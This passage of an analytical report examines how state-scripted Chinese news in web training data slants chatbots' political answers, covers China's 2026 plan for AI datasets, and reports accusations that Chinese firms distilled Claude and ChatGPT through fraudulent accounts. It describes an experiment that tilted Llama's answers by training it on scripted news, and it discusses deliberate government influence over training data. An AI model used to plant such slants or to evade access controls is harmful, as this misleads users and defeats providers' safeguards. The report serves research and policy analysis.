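OpenAI and Anthropic might have removed state-coordinated text before training. To find out, the researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished this text from the rest of the Chinese web. They gave five commercial models the first ten words of each phrase and asked them to complete it. As a control, they did the same with 1,000 phrases typical of other Chinese web pages.

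The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the control phrases. Low rates are normal in such tests. Earlier researchers estimated that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had memorised about 1% of its training data.

The scoring was lenient. An ending counted as memorised if less than 40% of the characters had to be changed to match the original. In one case, the correct ending had 19 characters, beginning with a stock phrase about modernising China's system of government. The model got the first 12 right and then wrote something else. This still counted as memorised because the remaining 7 characters were only 37% of the ending.

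A model could have learned a stock phrase like that from a speech, a law or a foreign news report, so completing it does not prove that the model trained on state newspapers. The researchers estimate that the state phrases were harder to predict than the control phrases, so the models did not complete them simply because they were easier to guess. They also found that models reproduced some three-sentence passages chosen at random from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed, which is better evidence of training on the articles themselves.

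### Training a model on scripted news

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had learned from very little Chinese. They trained separate versions on three kinds of Chinese text:

- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX, with the pages that matched state text removed

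Each version trained on up to 64,000 documents, and the team saved a copy after every 6,400. They gave every copy the same post-training in English so that it could answer questions, then asked each one 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than that of the base model, which had received only the post-training.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave more favourable answers in Chinese almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made its answers more favourable, but by less. The comparison with unscripted news is the most useful because those articles covered similar events in the same years. It shows that something about the scripted text itself, beyond its subject or language, affected the answers.

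The researchers illustrate the difference with answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?"

| Added training | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| 64,000 ordinary web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| 64,000 unscripted news articles | No, it has a hybrid system |
| 64,000 scripted news articles | No, it is a socialist democracy |

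The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. A model would score 100% if every answer became only slightly more favourable.

The experiment's conditions also made an effect more likely than in commercial training. All of the added text was scripted news, while state phrasing appeared in 1.64% of CulturaX's Chinese documents. The model also trained on the scripted news last, and models tend to retain more of what they learn late in training. This may be why the slant survived post-training, which removed most of the planted company preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiment. Waight's team replicated the result on Llama 3.1, a newer Meta model, but they do not claim to know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training. The experiment shows the direction in which scripted news shifts a model, but it does not measure how much such news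 has shifted ChatGPT.

The effect also spread to other languages. It was largest in Chinese, followed by Japanese, which shares many written characters with Chinese, and was smaller in Korean. Answers in English changed too. The researchers concluded that if commercial models had trained on similar text, their answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

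### The same question in Chinese and English

They tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. Nine research assistants compared the answers in pairs, with both translated into one language to hide which was originally in Chinese. For questions about China, they rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so the Chinese-language answers were not just more positive about everything.

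The team then used AI models as judges to compare more chatbots on a larger set of questions. The Chinese-language answer about China was more favourable in 68.8% of pairs for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Of each company's two models, the larger one had the higher percentage.

A simpler explanation is that people who write in Chinese tend to think well of China, whatever their government publishes. The researchers recognise this as the main difficulty. The Llama experiment suggests that this explanation accounts for part of the gap, because ordinary Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable. But the state censors the internet those pages came from, so they don't show what people would write freely.

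Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favorably in Chinese than in English, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. This result fits state influence better than national pride, since pride would not explain a warmer account of North Korea but a state press friendly to its government could.

The comparison also can't show which answer is more accurate. English-language text may be too harsh about China on some questions, and a model trained on it would give harsher answers in English.

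The fifth study tested whether the pattern depended on the researchers' own questions by using real ones that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. These came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. In a sample of Chinese-language political requests from WildChat, half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and 30% were for information or an opinion. The slant can therefore reach people who never asked for a political judgement and end up in documents they share with others.

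The studies measured how favourable the models' answers were, not what the models refused to discuss. "Censorship" is therefore not quite the right word, though Osmonbekov (2026) reported the findings in Fortune as a sign that American models may not be "entirely immune" from Beijing's censorship. Influence through training data is also much weaker than direct control of a developer. When the team compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model gave the more favourable answer about China to 99% of the questions.

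### Thirty-seven countries

If state control of the media explains the Chinese result, other countries with controlled media should show the same pattern. The sixth study covered 37 countries other than China, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, so most text in that language probably came from one country's media. The researchers asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the local language, and compared the answers with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

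The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in that country's language was more favourable to those in power. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or the local-language answer was slightly more critical.

This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. For example, English-language journalists may write more harshly about authoritarian governments, which would widen the gap even if local text were neutral. The researchers repeated the comparison with Spanish and Chinese in place of English, and the pattern held except for Claude Sonnet in the Chinese comparison. They also asked the models about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages and did not find the same trend, so the models were not more positive about every government in those languages.

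Such governments publish favourable text and stop other people from publishing criticism, and the study cannot separate the effects of the two. A model trained on what remains could give a flattering answer even if it had never learned from a scripted article.

### Repeating the tests on newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by the time it appeared, the companies had essentially retired the models it covers. So the researchers repeated three of the studies on models from 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and put the results on a website.

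| Test | Result | Change in method |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised phrases | Newer and larger models complete more of them | New models may write longer answers, and a match anywhere in the answer counts |
| Chinese and English answers | All nine models are more favourable about China in Chinese | Six AI judges, with refused questions left out |
| 37 countries | Less press freedom still goes with more favourable local answers | Refused questions left out, and two models have a single judge |

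The rise in memorisation is hard to interpret. *Memorization Evidence* reports rescoring the old models under the looser matching rule, which is fair. But the new models could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the old ones, so they had more chances to produce a match. They also had an explicit instruction to continue the text without comment. Newer models probably memorise more because they are larger, but part of the increase could come from the new procedure.

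Leaving out refusals affects some models much more than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in at least one language, according to *Model Audit*. If it refused mainly the most sensitive questions, its score mainly reflects how it handles the less sensitive ones.

A model with a small gap between languages can still be slanted. DeepSeek V4 Pro's gap is small because its English answers about China are already very favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* compared models with one another in the same language and found that V4 Pro had about 40 times the average model's odds of giving the more favourable answer about China.

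The newer results show that the language gap has lasted, but the evidence that scripted news can cause it still comes from two older Llama models. Nobody has repeated the training experiment on a model from 2026.

### How much state media the web data contains

For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), Li, Haider and colleagues looked beyond China and extracted 118 million articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open training datasets made from Common Crawl. They released the collection in October 2026. They count independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, and use ratings from the State Media Monitor database to record whether each outlet's government controls what it publishes.

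In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. This sounds like a flood of propaganda, but all state media together made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English data. Multiplying the two figures gives a different picture:

| English crawls | All state media | Controlled outlets | Independent outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.36% of pages | 0.14% | 0.22% |
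| Early 2017 | 0.6% | about 0.36% | about 0.24% |
| 2025 | 0.19% | 0.18% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of the English data was slightly larger in 2025 than in 2013, but about half what it was in 2017. The independent outlets almost disappeared from the data.

Li and colleagues applied State Media Monitor's 2025 ratings to every year, which slightly exaggerates the change. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%.

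A share of 0.18% is small, but it is about 90 times the largest share that Pravda's English-language site could have had in a monthly crawl. Chinese state outlets account for 2.35 million of the English pages in that share, fewer than Russia's 8.26 million and Qatar's 3.58 million.

State media make up far more of the text in some smaller languages:

| Language | State media's share of web pages | Part of that from controlled outlets |
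|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | Not reported |

The high Uyghur figure does not necessarily reflect Chinese state media, because the controlled group now includes Radio Free Asia, an American-funded outlet that has long reported in Uyghur on China's treatment of the Uyghurs.

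The 0.2% for Chinese is compatible with the 1.64% that Waight's team found, because Li's team counted pages on state outlets' own websites, while Waight's team looked for state phrasing anywhere. Only 12% of Waight's matches came from known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%. The close agreement is partly luck, because the datasets and lists of websites differ. Still, it suggests that a developer who removed every state outlet from the Chinese data would leave most of the official phrasing in place.

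### What happens when a model retrieves state media

Li's team also tested whether state media change a model's answers when the model retrieves articles before answering. The researchers controlled the database of articles. They used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea. The questions were in the languages of the countries that claim the territories, and each asked the model to choose which country a territory belongs to.

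In one version, the database for each question held only state media from the country whose language the question used, so a question in Russian retrieved articles from Russian state outlets. This pushed answers towards that country's claim. The effect was strongest with English-language articles, which governments publish mainly for foreigners. The researchers don't yet know whether the English articles are more slanted or whether models give English text more weight.

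In another version, the database mixed the state media of all the claimants. Answers then varied less between languages, but they agreed least with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard of accuracy. Across all versions, retrieving state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 tests, left it unchanged in 6 and raised it in 2. Retrieving from Wikipedia raised agreement in 7 of 8 tests, as expected when Wikipedia is also the standard.

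The four models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, were old and could retrieve only what the researchers supplied. A real chatbot searches a web where state outlets compete with newspapers and reference works. The version with one country's media is closest to real use when a single government's outlets dominate a subject or a language.

That happens in English too. The researchers analysed 215,984 English articles from controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones, and sorted their facts into 1,476 topics. More than 1,100 of these contained only facts from the Russian side.

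### Why free outlets gain ground

State media have an advantage in getting into training data because governments fund them, so they rarely need paywalls and have no reason to block crawlers. Independent newspapers depend on subscriptions and advertising, which gives them a reason to restrict access. Waight and colleagues give the example of the New York Times, which is suing to stop AI companies from using its articles without payment.

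Li's team found this effect in the crawl data. Controlled outlets gained on independent ones in 2016 because the number of controlled pages more than doubled. They gained again from late 2024 because independent outlets blocked crawlers, which reduced the number of independent pages several-fold, while the number of controlled pages changed far less.

Those independent outlets are public broadcasters, many of which have no paywall to protect. Li's figures exclude private newspapers, so they don't measure how much reporting the archive has lost in total.

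Retrieval works in a similar way. The American think tank FDD (2026) argues that chatbots tend to link to freely accessible pages, and so often link to state media when the best-known Western reporting is behind a paywall. It adds that most major news organisations block AI companies' crawlers because the companies do not pay them.

Developers can reduce the imbalance by licensing newspaper archives, which won't show up in studies of Common Crawl. Common Crawl also still holds the independent reporting it collected before the outlets opted out. The imbalance will be greatest for events since 2024 and for developers who can't afford licences.

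### Influence without intent

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence they found has so far been "indirect and unintentional". The dates support this view, since the scripted articles come from 2012 to 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of 2022. The officials who wrote the scripts were almost certainly thinking of newspaper readers. The researchers call the process institutional influence. "Before AI systems can influence politics, politics can influence AI," team member Joshua Tucker said in a UC San Diego news release.

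In a smaller study, the team asked models about vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries. The results suggested that public health bodies also shape what models learn, especially in languages spoken mainly in one country. Any institution can have this effect, even without producing propaganda, if it publishes a great deal of consistently worded text in a language with little other text.

The researchers argue that governments now have a reason to influence models' training data deliberately, after doing so by accident. In Good Authority, they write that they have no evidence that governments have already tried, but "every reason to believe they'll try". The argument is plausible but has some gaps.

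None of the six studies measured whether the models' answers changed anyone's mind. The researchers rely instead on other work showing that chatbots can persuade people, but a slightly warmer description of the National People's Congress may have little effect on a reader.

A government also already gets the present effect without publishing extra text, so the value of publishing more depends on how much that would increase the effect. To double the amount of state phrasing in CulturaX's Chinese data, China would need to get about 3.1 million more documents through the filters. It could probably do so, but no experiment has measured how much those additional documents would increase the effect.

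State text has its largest effect on answers in the state's own language, and in most of the 37 countries, the people who ask questions in that language live under the government that controls the media. This could give an authoritarian government a strong motive to get state text into training data. A foreign chatbot might give citizens franker answers than any local newspaper would print, and state text in the training data makes those answers less frank. This motive is about control at home, and it would apply just as well if AI never changed the balance of power between countries.

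A government would do better to publish in foreigners' languages if it wants to influence them, though in English it would face far more competing text. Languages spoken across borders are an exception, as the NATO centre's results for questions in Russian in Latvia and Sweden suggest.

Deliberate influence might also be impossible to recognise. A government that wanted to benefit from this process could keep its news sites free and open to crawlers while independent publishers withdrew, and its outlets would look exactly as they do now. Supplying datasets directly to developers, as China plans to do, is easier to identify as a choice about AI, although a government can have commercial reasons for that too.

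## China's plan to supply training data at home and abroad

In June 2026, China's National Data Administration published a plan for "high-quality industry datasets", meaning data that developers can use directly to train AI models. The agency was set up in 2023 and coordinates the country's data policy. The state broadcaster CCTV called the plan the first systematic national measure on data for AI, according to the Hong Kong news site etnet. The plan mostly concerns factories, hospitals and robots, but Chinese institutions have also released general text that developers anywhere can use, and in July the government offered data to developing countries.

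### Plenty of data in separate places

Chinese companies and government departments hold huge amounts of data, but they rarely share it. In *China wants to shape what the World’s AI knows*, an August 2026 New York Times analysis by Pierson and Wang, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says that Chinese AI labs struggle to find enough useful data, and that this is one reason they rely on distillation.

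The government has worked on this problem for over a decade. *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman, 2026) traces a phrase in the June plan, "physically distributed but logically centralized", to a 2015 policy on sharing data between departments. The phrase means that each organisation keeps its own data while a central platform lists what exists. The National Data Administration's *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"*, which covers 2024 to 2026, also aims to remove barriers between data holders.

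A newer difficulty is finding data to train robots, because web pages contain little of what they need to learn, such as how hard to grip a cup. CSET (2026), a Georgetown University research centre that published a translation of the draft plan, describes data as a growing bottleneck for Chinese AI, particularly for systems that interact with the physical world. On May 31, 2026, Liu Liehong, who heads the data administration, gave a speech on datasets for such systems, summarised in Xinhua's *National Data Administration: Advancing Embodied Intelligence Through Robust Data Engineering* (2026).

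### The six actions

The plan has six parts. Their names below follow an official English summary, *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2026). The measures come mainly from the draft, *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (National Data Administration, 2026).

| Action | Main measures |
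|---|---|
| Strengthen foundations and expand capacity | Build datasets for named industries, robots and AI agents |
| Tackle annotation bottlenecks | Combine expert labelling with software, and train more annotators |
| Improve quality and efficiency | Set national standards and tests, and generate synthetic data where real data is scarce |
| Enable industrial applications | Run demonstration projects and train on the data that AI products generate in use |
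| Strengthen governance and services | Build a national dataset platform and settle rules on data rights and ethics |
| Unlock data value | Let owners sell datasets, charge for access or borrow against them |

The targets for the end of 2028 contain no numbers, so officials could declare almost any outcome a success. By then, the administration wants "a range of" datasets that have proved useful in practice, along with showcase applications, leading data companies, skilled workers, standards and tools.

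The most specific change is to annotation, or labelling, which adds to raw data the information a model should learn from it, such as the outline of a tumour in a scan. Large numbers of people used to do this work for low pay. The administration now wants specialists to label data for post-training, including data that teaches logical reasoning. The draft proposes a register of certified experts in each industry. Software would do more of the routine work, and people would correct its labels or a second model would check them. Universities would add courses in labelling, and the draft encourages graduates to take up the work.

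Pierson and Wang write that American companies such as Mercor and Scale AI already hire mathematicians to annotate proofs and lawyers to mark up briefs. China has a large workforce to build on. Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) reports that seven pilot cities employed about 140,000 people in annotation at the end of June, though it does not say how many were experts. The administration and the education ministry have since set up a committee to improve vocational training in data work by 2030, according to Global Times' *China launches national committee to strengthen data-related talent development*.

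### From the April draft to the June text

The administration invited comments on the draft for one week in April, adopted the final plan on June 3 and published it on June 8. The six actions and the 2028 targets stayed the same. Hoffman counts 19 industry sectors in the final text, up from 18 in the draft. The new one is social credit, a system that combines records from courts, tax offices and other authorities. World models, which predict how physical surroundings will change, seem to have gained importance. The draft called only for planning for them, while CCTV's account of the final text lists them among the priorities for faster work.

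The draft also proposed to "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use under copyright", which would let developers train on more material without the owner's permission. This could have given Chinese developers an advantage over American ones, whom publishers are suing. The official summary of the final plan mentions data rights but not copyright. Trivium China's *NDA’s sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) suggests that the authorities are struggling with intellectual property in data for AI. On June 4, the day after adopting the plan, Liu met legal scholars and companies including DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent to discuss better data rules, etnet reported. The administration had probably not yet settled the copyright question.

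Sharing data abroad is only a small part of the plan. Pierson and Wang write that the plan calls on China to share its datasets worldwide, but the draft is much vaguer, encouraging organisations that build datasets to "actively participate in the development of the global data ecosystem". Another passage encourages institutions to release basic datasets as public goods, without mentioning foreign users. The official summary of the final plan does not mention other countries.

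### What the official count measures

The government regularly announces how many high-quality datasets the country has built:

| Date | Datasets | Total volume |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Over 35,000 | Over 400 petabytes |
| End of 2025 | Over 100,000 | About 890 petabytes (calculated) |
| June 2026 | About 120,000 | Over 1,565 petabytes |
| August 2026 | Over 126,000 | Over 1,815 petabytes |

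The first row comes from Hoffman, the second from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集12万个* (2026), the third from Xinhua, and the last from WAM's *China's data economy hits 6.78 trillion yuan amid AI boom* (2026). The newspaper gives the volume at the end of 2025 only as about 310 times the digital resources of the National Library of China. Xinhua equates 1,565 petabytes with about 547 times those resources, which implies roughly 890 petabytes at the end of 2025.

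These volumes must consist mostly of material bulkier than text, such as video, medical scans and sensor readings, or of repeated copies of the same data. Epoch AI's central estimate of all usable public human text is 300 trillion tokens. At roughly five bytes per token, that would fill 1.5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), or about a thousandth of the Chinese total in June 2026. The Chinese figures therefore can't be meaningfully compared with the size of Common Crawl or Olmo 3's training data.

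The count also does not show how many of the datasets anyone has used to train a model, how much they overlap, or who can obtain them. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超12.6万个，总体量超1815PB* (2026) reports that the national platform had published just over 1,700 datasets since its launch in April, about 1.3% of the total. That figure needs confirmation because the article is labelled as AI-generated from third-party data. If it is right, almost all of the datasets are still missing from the platform meant to make them easy to find.

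Some of the growth in high-quality datasets may be relabelling. The number of datasets nearly tripled in the second half of 2025, and the official technical standards defining a high-quality dataset appeared that August, so organisations could then have counted data they already held. The city of Beijing's target also suggests that the national standard is loose. The city aims to build 200 high-quality datasets for its advanced industries by 2028, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *北京力爭 建200個高精尖數據集*, while the national total rose by about 6,000 in two months.

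### Rules on what the data may contain

The August 2025 standards include political requirements as well as technical ones. Hoffman lists five measures of a dataset's quality: large scale, robust security, "correct" viewpoint, good results and wide application. The standards also exclude illegal content from training data, which they define to include "content that violates socialist core values", discriminatory material and anything that infringes other people's rights.

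A developer could apply such a rule with a content filter like the one used for JoyAI-LLM Flash. The draft plan would have organisations across the country accept one another's evaluations under the standards, so a dataset that passed once would count as approved everywhere. A dataset that failed because of its viewpoint might have trouble finding a buyer.

The requirement matters far more for some data than for other data, since temperature readings from a steel furnace have no viewpoint. The standards divide datasets into three classes:

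| Class | Typical sources | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Encyclopedias and internet platforms | Low |
| General industry knowledge | Academic papers, industry reports and official documents | Low |
| Specialised industry knowledge | Organisations' internal systems | High |

The draft plan covers only the two industry classes, not general knowledge, where a rule about correct viewpoints would have the most effect. The classes also suggest which data China is likely to give away. Internal industrial records are the most valuable for building better products, but China has a reason to keep them at home because they are highly sensitive. General knowledge is easier to export, and political filtering would leave the most noticeable gaps there.

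Hoffman is more concerned about state control within China. She argues that better data sharing will make police systems and social credit more effective, and notes that state-supervised data exchanges keep records of who trades what. Under a 2021 law, the exchanges must give data to security agencies on request. State control is compatible with industrial policy, because a catalogue that helps a carmaker find driving data also lets the state see who has it.

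### WanJuan

WanJuan, the best-known Chinese dataset for foreign developers, is separate from the June plan and may predate its publication. The name is Chinese for "ten thousand scrolls", and the dataset comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Pierson and Wang call it the largest of a handful of Chinese datasets that developers can download free from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. It covers history, law, current events, medicine, literature and sport, and is available in Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese.

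Its makers designed the collection to align with "mainstream Chinese values". This could mean light filtering to remove pornography and fraud, or leaving out most criticism of the Communist Party. The phrase is even less clear when applied to Thai or Arabic text, much of which has nothing to do with China. To find out, researchers could search the Chinese part for scripted news, as Waight and colleagues did with CulturaX, and compare the number of matches with that in an ordinary web collection. In the other languages, they could check whether pages on subjects such as Taiwan or Xinjiang are missing.

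Pierson and Wang say that developers could use WanJuan as a starting point for building or fine-tuning models, but they do not name any developer that has. Without evidence of use, nobody can say how much influence it has. Free availability is weak evidence of influence, because developers choose among many free datasets and mix them. WanJuan probably has its best chance of being adopted for Thai, since little cleaned Thai text is available. A Thai developer has good reason to take any large, clean collection, and might not examine its treatment of Chinese politics.

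### The complaint about English

Well before the plan, Chinese researchers had objected to models trained mainly on English. In 2023, a team at the Beijing Institute of Technology published a test of ChatGPT in Chinese. The chatbot described the basketball player Yao Ming as the first Chinese woman to play professionally in the United States, and it confused two classic novels written two centuries apart. The team also objected to "biased commentary about China" and to the chatbot's failure to "evade or refuse to answer political questions about China".

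The mistakes about Yao Ming and the novels are a good argument for more Chinese training data, but they aren't evidence against Western values. A country on good terms with the United States could make the same complaint. OpenAI has updated ChatGPT many times since, so these particular errors may be gone.

The charge of bias is harder to dismiss than foreign critics sometimes admit. English-language text reflects its writers' assumptions, including those about human rights and the status of Taiwan, and a model has no neutral default. A government can reasonably object when a foreign company's choice of data determines how a model describes the country to its citizens.

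But the last objection, that ChatGPT answered political questions, is a request for censorship. More Chinese data would not satisfy it unless someone also controlled what the data contained or trained the model to refuse such questions. Chinese curation also doesn't give other countries a neutral alternative, because a collection that excludes violations of socialist core values omits some positions by design. English text includes both fierce criticism and defences of the American government, although models may not represent the two fairly.

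### The offer to developing countries

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China pledged to share data with dozens of attending developing countries to help them build their own AI systems. Pierson and Wang do not say which datasets China promised or on what terms. The offer could cover anything from crop and weather records to more collections like WanJuan.

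The plan appeals to these countries because they have little text in their own languages and little money for licences, and because companies from richer countries have been collecting their data for years. A dataset they can inspect and combine with their own leaves them more choice than a finished chatbot would.

Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council expects the data to bring "technological lock-in that is good for Chinese companies and good for Beijing’s influence". She thinks the datasets will attract developers in countries where cheap Chinese models are already popular. But lock-in seems more likely to come from those models than from the datasets. A developer can use a downloaded dataset to train an American or French model, and China can't withdraw the copy. Data would create dependence if it came in formats that worked best with Chinese software, or if users needed regular updates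 that only China could supply. If the recipients use the data to build their own models, they may depend less on China.

### Industrial policy and political influence

The plan is mainly about catching up in industry. It covers farming, energy, transport, healthcare and manufacturing, and much of it concerns standards, training and payment. Global Trade Alert's *China: Action plan to promote high-quality industry datasets for artificial intelligence* (2026) classifies it as state aid and rates it likely to harm foreign commercial interests. Lu told Pierson and Wang that "Resolving domestic hurdles for data flows is China’s top priority". The plan also tries to spread AI through the whole economy, much as Jeffrey Ding's theory would recommend.

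Critics who fear the export of political content have a stronger case with WanJuan. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute warns that exporting data "gives greater power for authoritarian states to dictate a chatbot’s values". The Llama 2 experiment with scripted Chinese news shows how this could happen. But WanJuan is a broad collection that includes sport and medicine, so its effect could be much weaker. Nobody has published a comparison of models trained with and without it.

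"Dictate" also overstates a dataset supplier's control, because the developer still decides how much of the data to use, what to add and how to post-train the model. Small developers with few alternatives have less of this freedom in practice, and they have even less if they use a finished Chinese model, whose maker has already made most of these choices.

### What officials say about competition

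Chinese officials and state researchers link data to AI competition more directly than anyone in the leaked Russian files does. In July 2026, Yu Xiaohui, president of the state-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, argued that countries compete over "a high-quality data supply" as well as models and computing power. He was writing for the data administration's website, in an article that Pierson and Wang quote. In September 2025, the China Academy of Industrial Internet described industrial datasets as an important means of "seizing the global high ground" in industrial AI and responding to international competition.

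The administration describes its work in more economic terms. Liu Liehong said in August 2026, "Wherever AI advances, we push forward the construction and application of high-quality datasets." At a meeting in Xiamen that the People's Daily reported on November 17, 2026, the administration set out to use China's many real-world settings to produce better data, and then to use that data to build more capable models and more competitive industries. The draft plan does not mention the United States or any other rival.

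These statements are direct evidence that people in the Chinese state expect data to affect the country's position in AI, but weaker evidence of how much that belief shaped the policy. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that Yu's academy helped write the official dataset guidelines, so he was partly promoting his own institution's work. China would also have ordinary economic reasons to link its hospitals' records or help its robot makers even if no other country were building AI.

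The statements concern capability and industry, and none includes a claim that China will become more powerful by changing foreign chatbots' answers about it. Thibaut comes closest when she says the overarching goal is "to make the world safer for the party", but she is a foreign analyst interpreting the policy. The Chinese complaint about Western bias does concern chatbots' answers, but a government that cares about its image would have that complaint whether or not it expected AI to change the balance of power.

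## The dispute over Chinese training on American models' outputs

Chinese developers who can't find enough usable data at home can get some through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. American companies and officials say several Chinese companies do this on an industrial scale, and call it theft. Chinese officials reply that distillation is common everywhere and that Washington wants a monopoly on AI.

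### What a strong model's answers are worth

A developer can choose the questions a strong model answers, which isn't possible with existing web pages. The developer can also have the model write out its reasoning and produce thousands of answers in the same format. The model can also write practice tasks for a weaker model, or grade that model's answers so that training rewards the good ones.

NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and government documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this method, known as distillation, appeals to teams short of computing power because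 they can reuse the results of one expensive query. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation may end up waiting for stronger companies to make the next breakthrough.

Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, is not unlawful in itself. Geoffrey Hinton and others formally introduced the technique in 2015, and AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Americans also train on the outputs of other developers' models. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, used text from Alibaba's Qwen3 to train Olmo 3.

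The companies' objection rests on their terms of use. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Anthropic forbids such use without permission and does not sell access to Claude in China. It is unsettled whether breaking these terms amounts to stealing intellectual property. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that nobody has established that a model's collected outputs are a trade secret. It suggests that a charge of unauthorised access might better fit the use of false accounts.

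### Sixteen million exchanges

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

| Company | Exchanges | Share | What the company sought |
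|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding by AI agents, and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Written-out reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe versions of political questions |

The average comes to about 670 exchanges per account:

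> 16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670

That average hides large differences. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which works out at 3,400 exchanges or more on each.

DeepSeek is the company American politicians mention most, yet it accounts for only 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges, or about 1%. Those could still be useful in post-training, since DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 samples to distil its R1 model into six smaller ones. For pretraining, even all 16 million would add little. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, they come to 16 billion tokens, about 0.3% of what the larger Olmo 3 model trained on. Coding sessions can run much longer, but at ten times that length the share would still be 3%.

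Nearly everything in the table is technical, except DeepSeek's request for censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic infers that DeepSeek probably wanted these to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, an American model's outputs helped train a Chinese model to avoid those topics. Anthropic has not said how many of the 150,000 exchanges involved such requests.

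Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This suggests that MiniMax wanted to train on outputs from the most capable model available.

Outsiders cannot check these claims, because Anthropic holds the account records it based them on. It also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the announcement to argue for chip export controls, which it has long supported. But other American companies reported similar activity the same month. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China on February 12 that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had collected its models' outputs. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* reported in April that DeepSeek had not publicly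 responded. Google described a much smaller campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, an American site on law and national security.

The list of accused companies grew in September. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that Anthropic had stopped further campaigns by seven laboratories in China since February. The radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reported that Anthropic linked the largest campaign to Alibaba. Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that one distillation case involved its most capable class of models, Fable and Mythos.

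On September 8, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA made the accusation official in a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the agencies put the scale at billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes the agencies as saying the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them. Reuters found Chinese government documents that encourage distillation in general, including a January 2026 policy package on AI in manufacturing, but no instructions to companies to distil American models.

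### The White House memorandum and the bill in Congress

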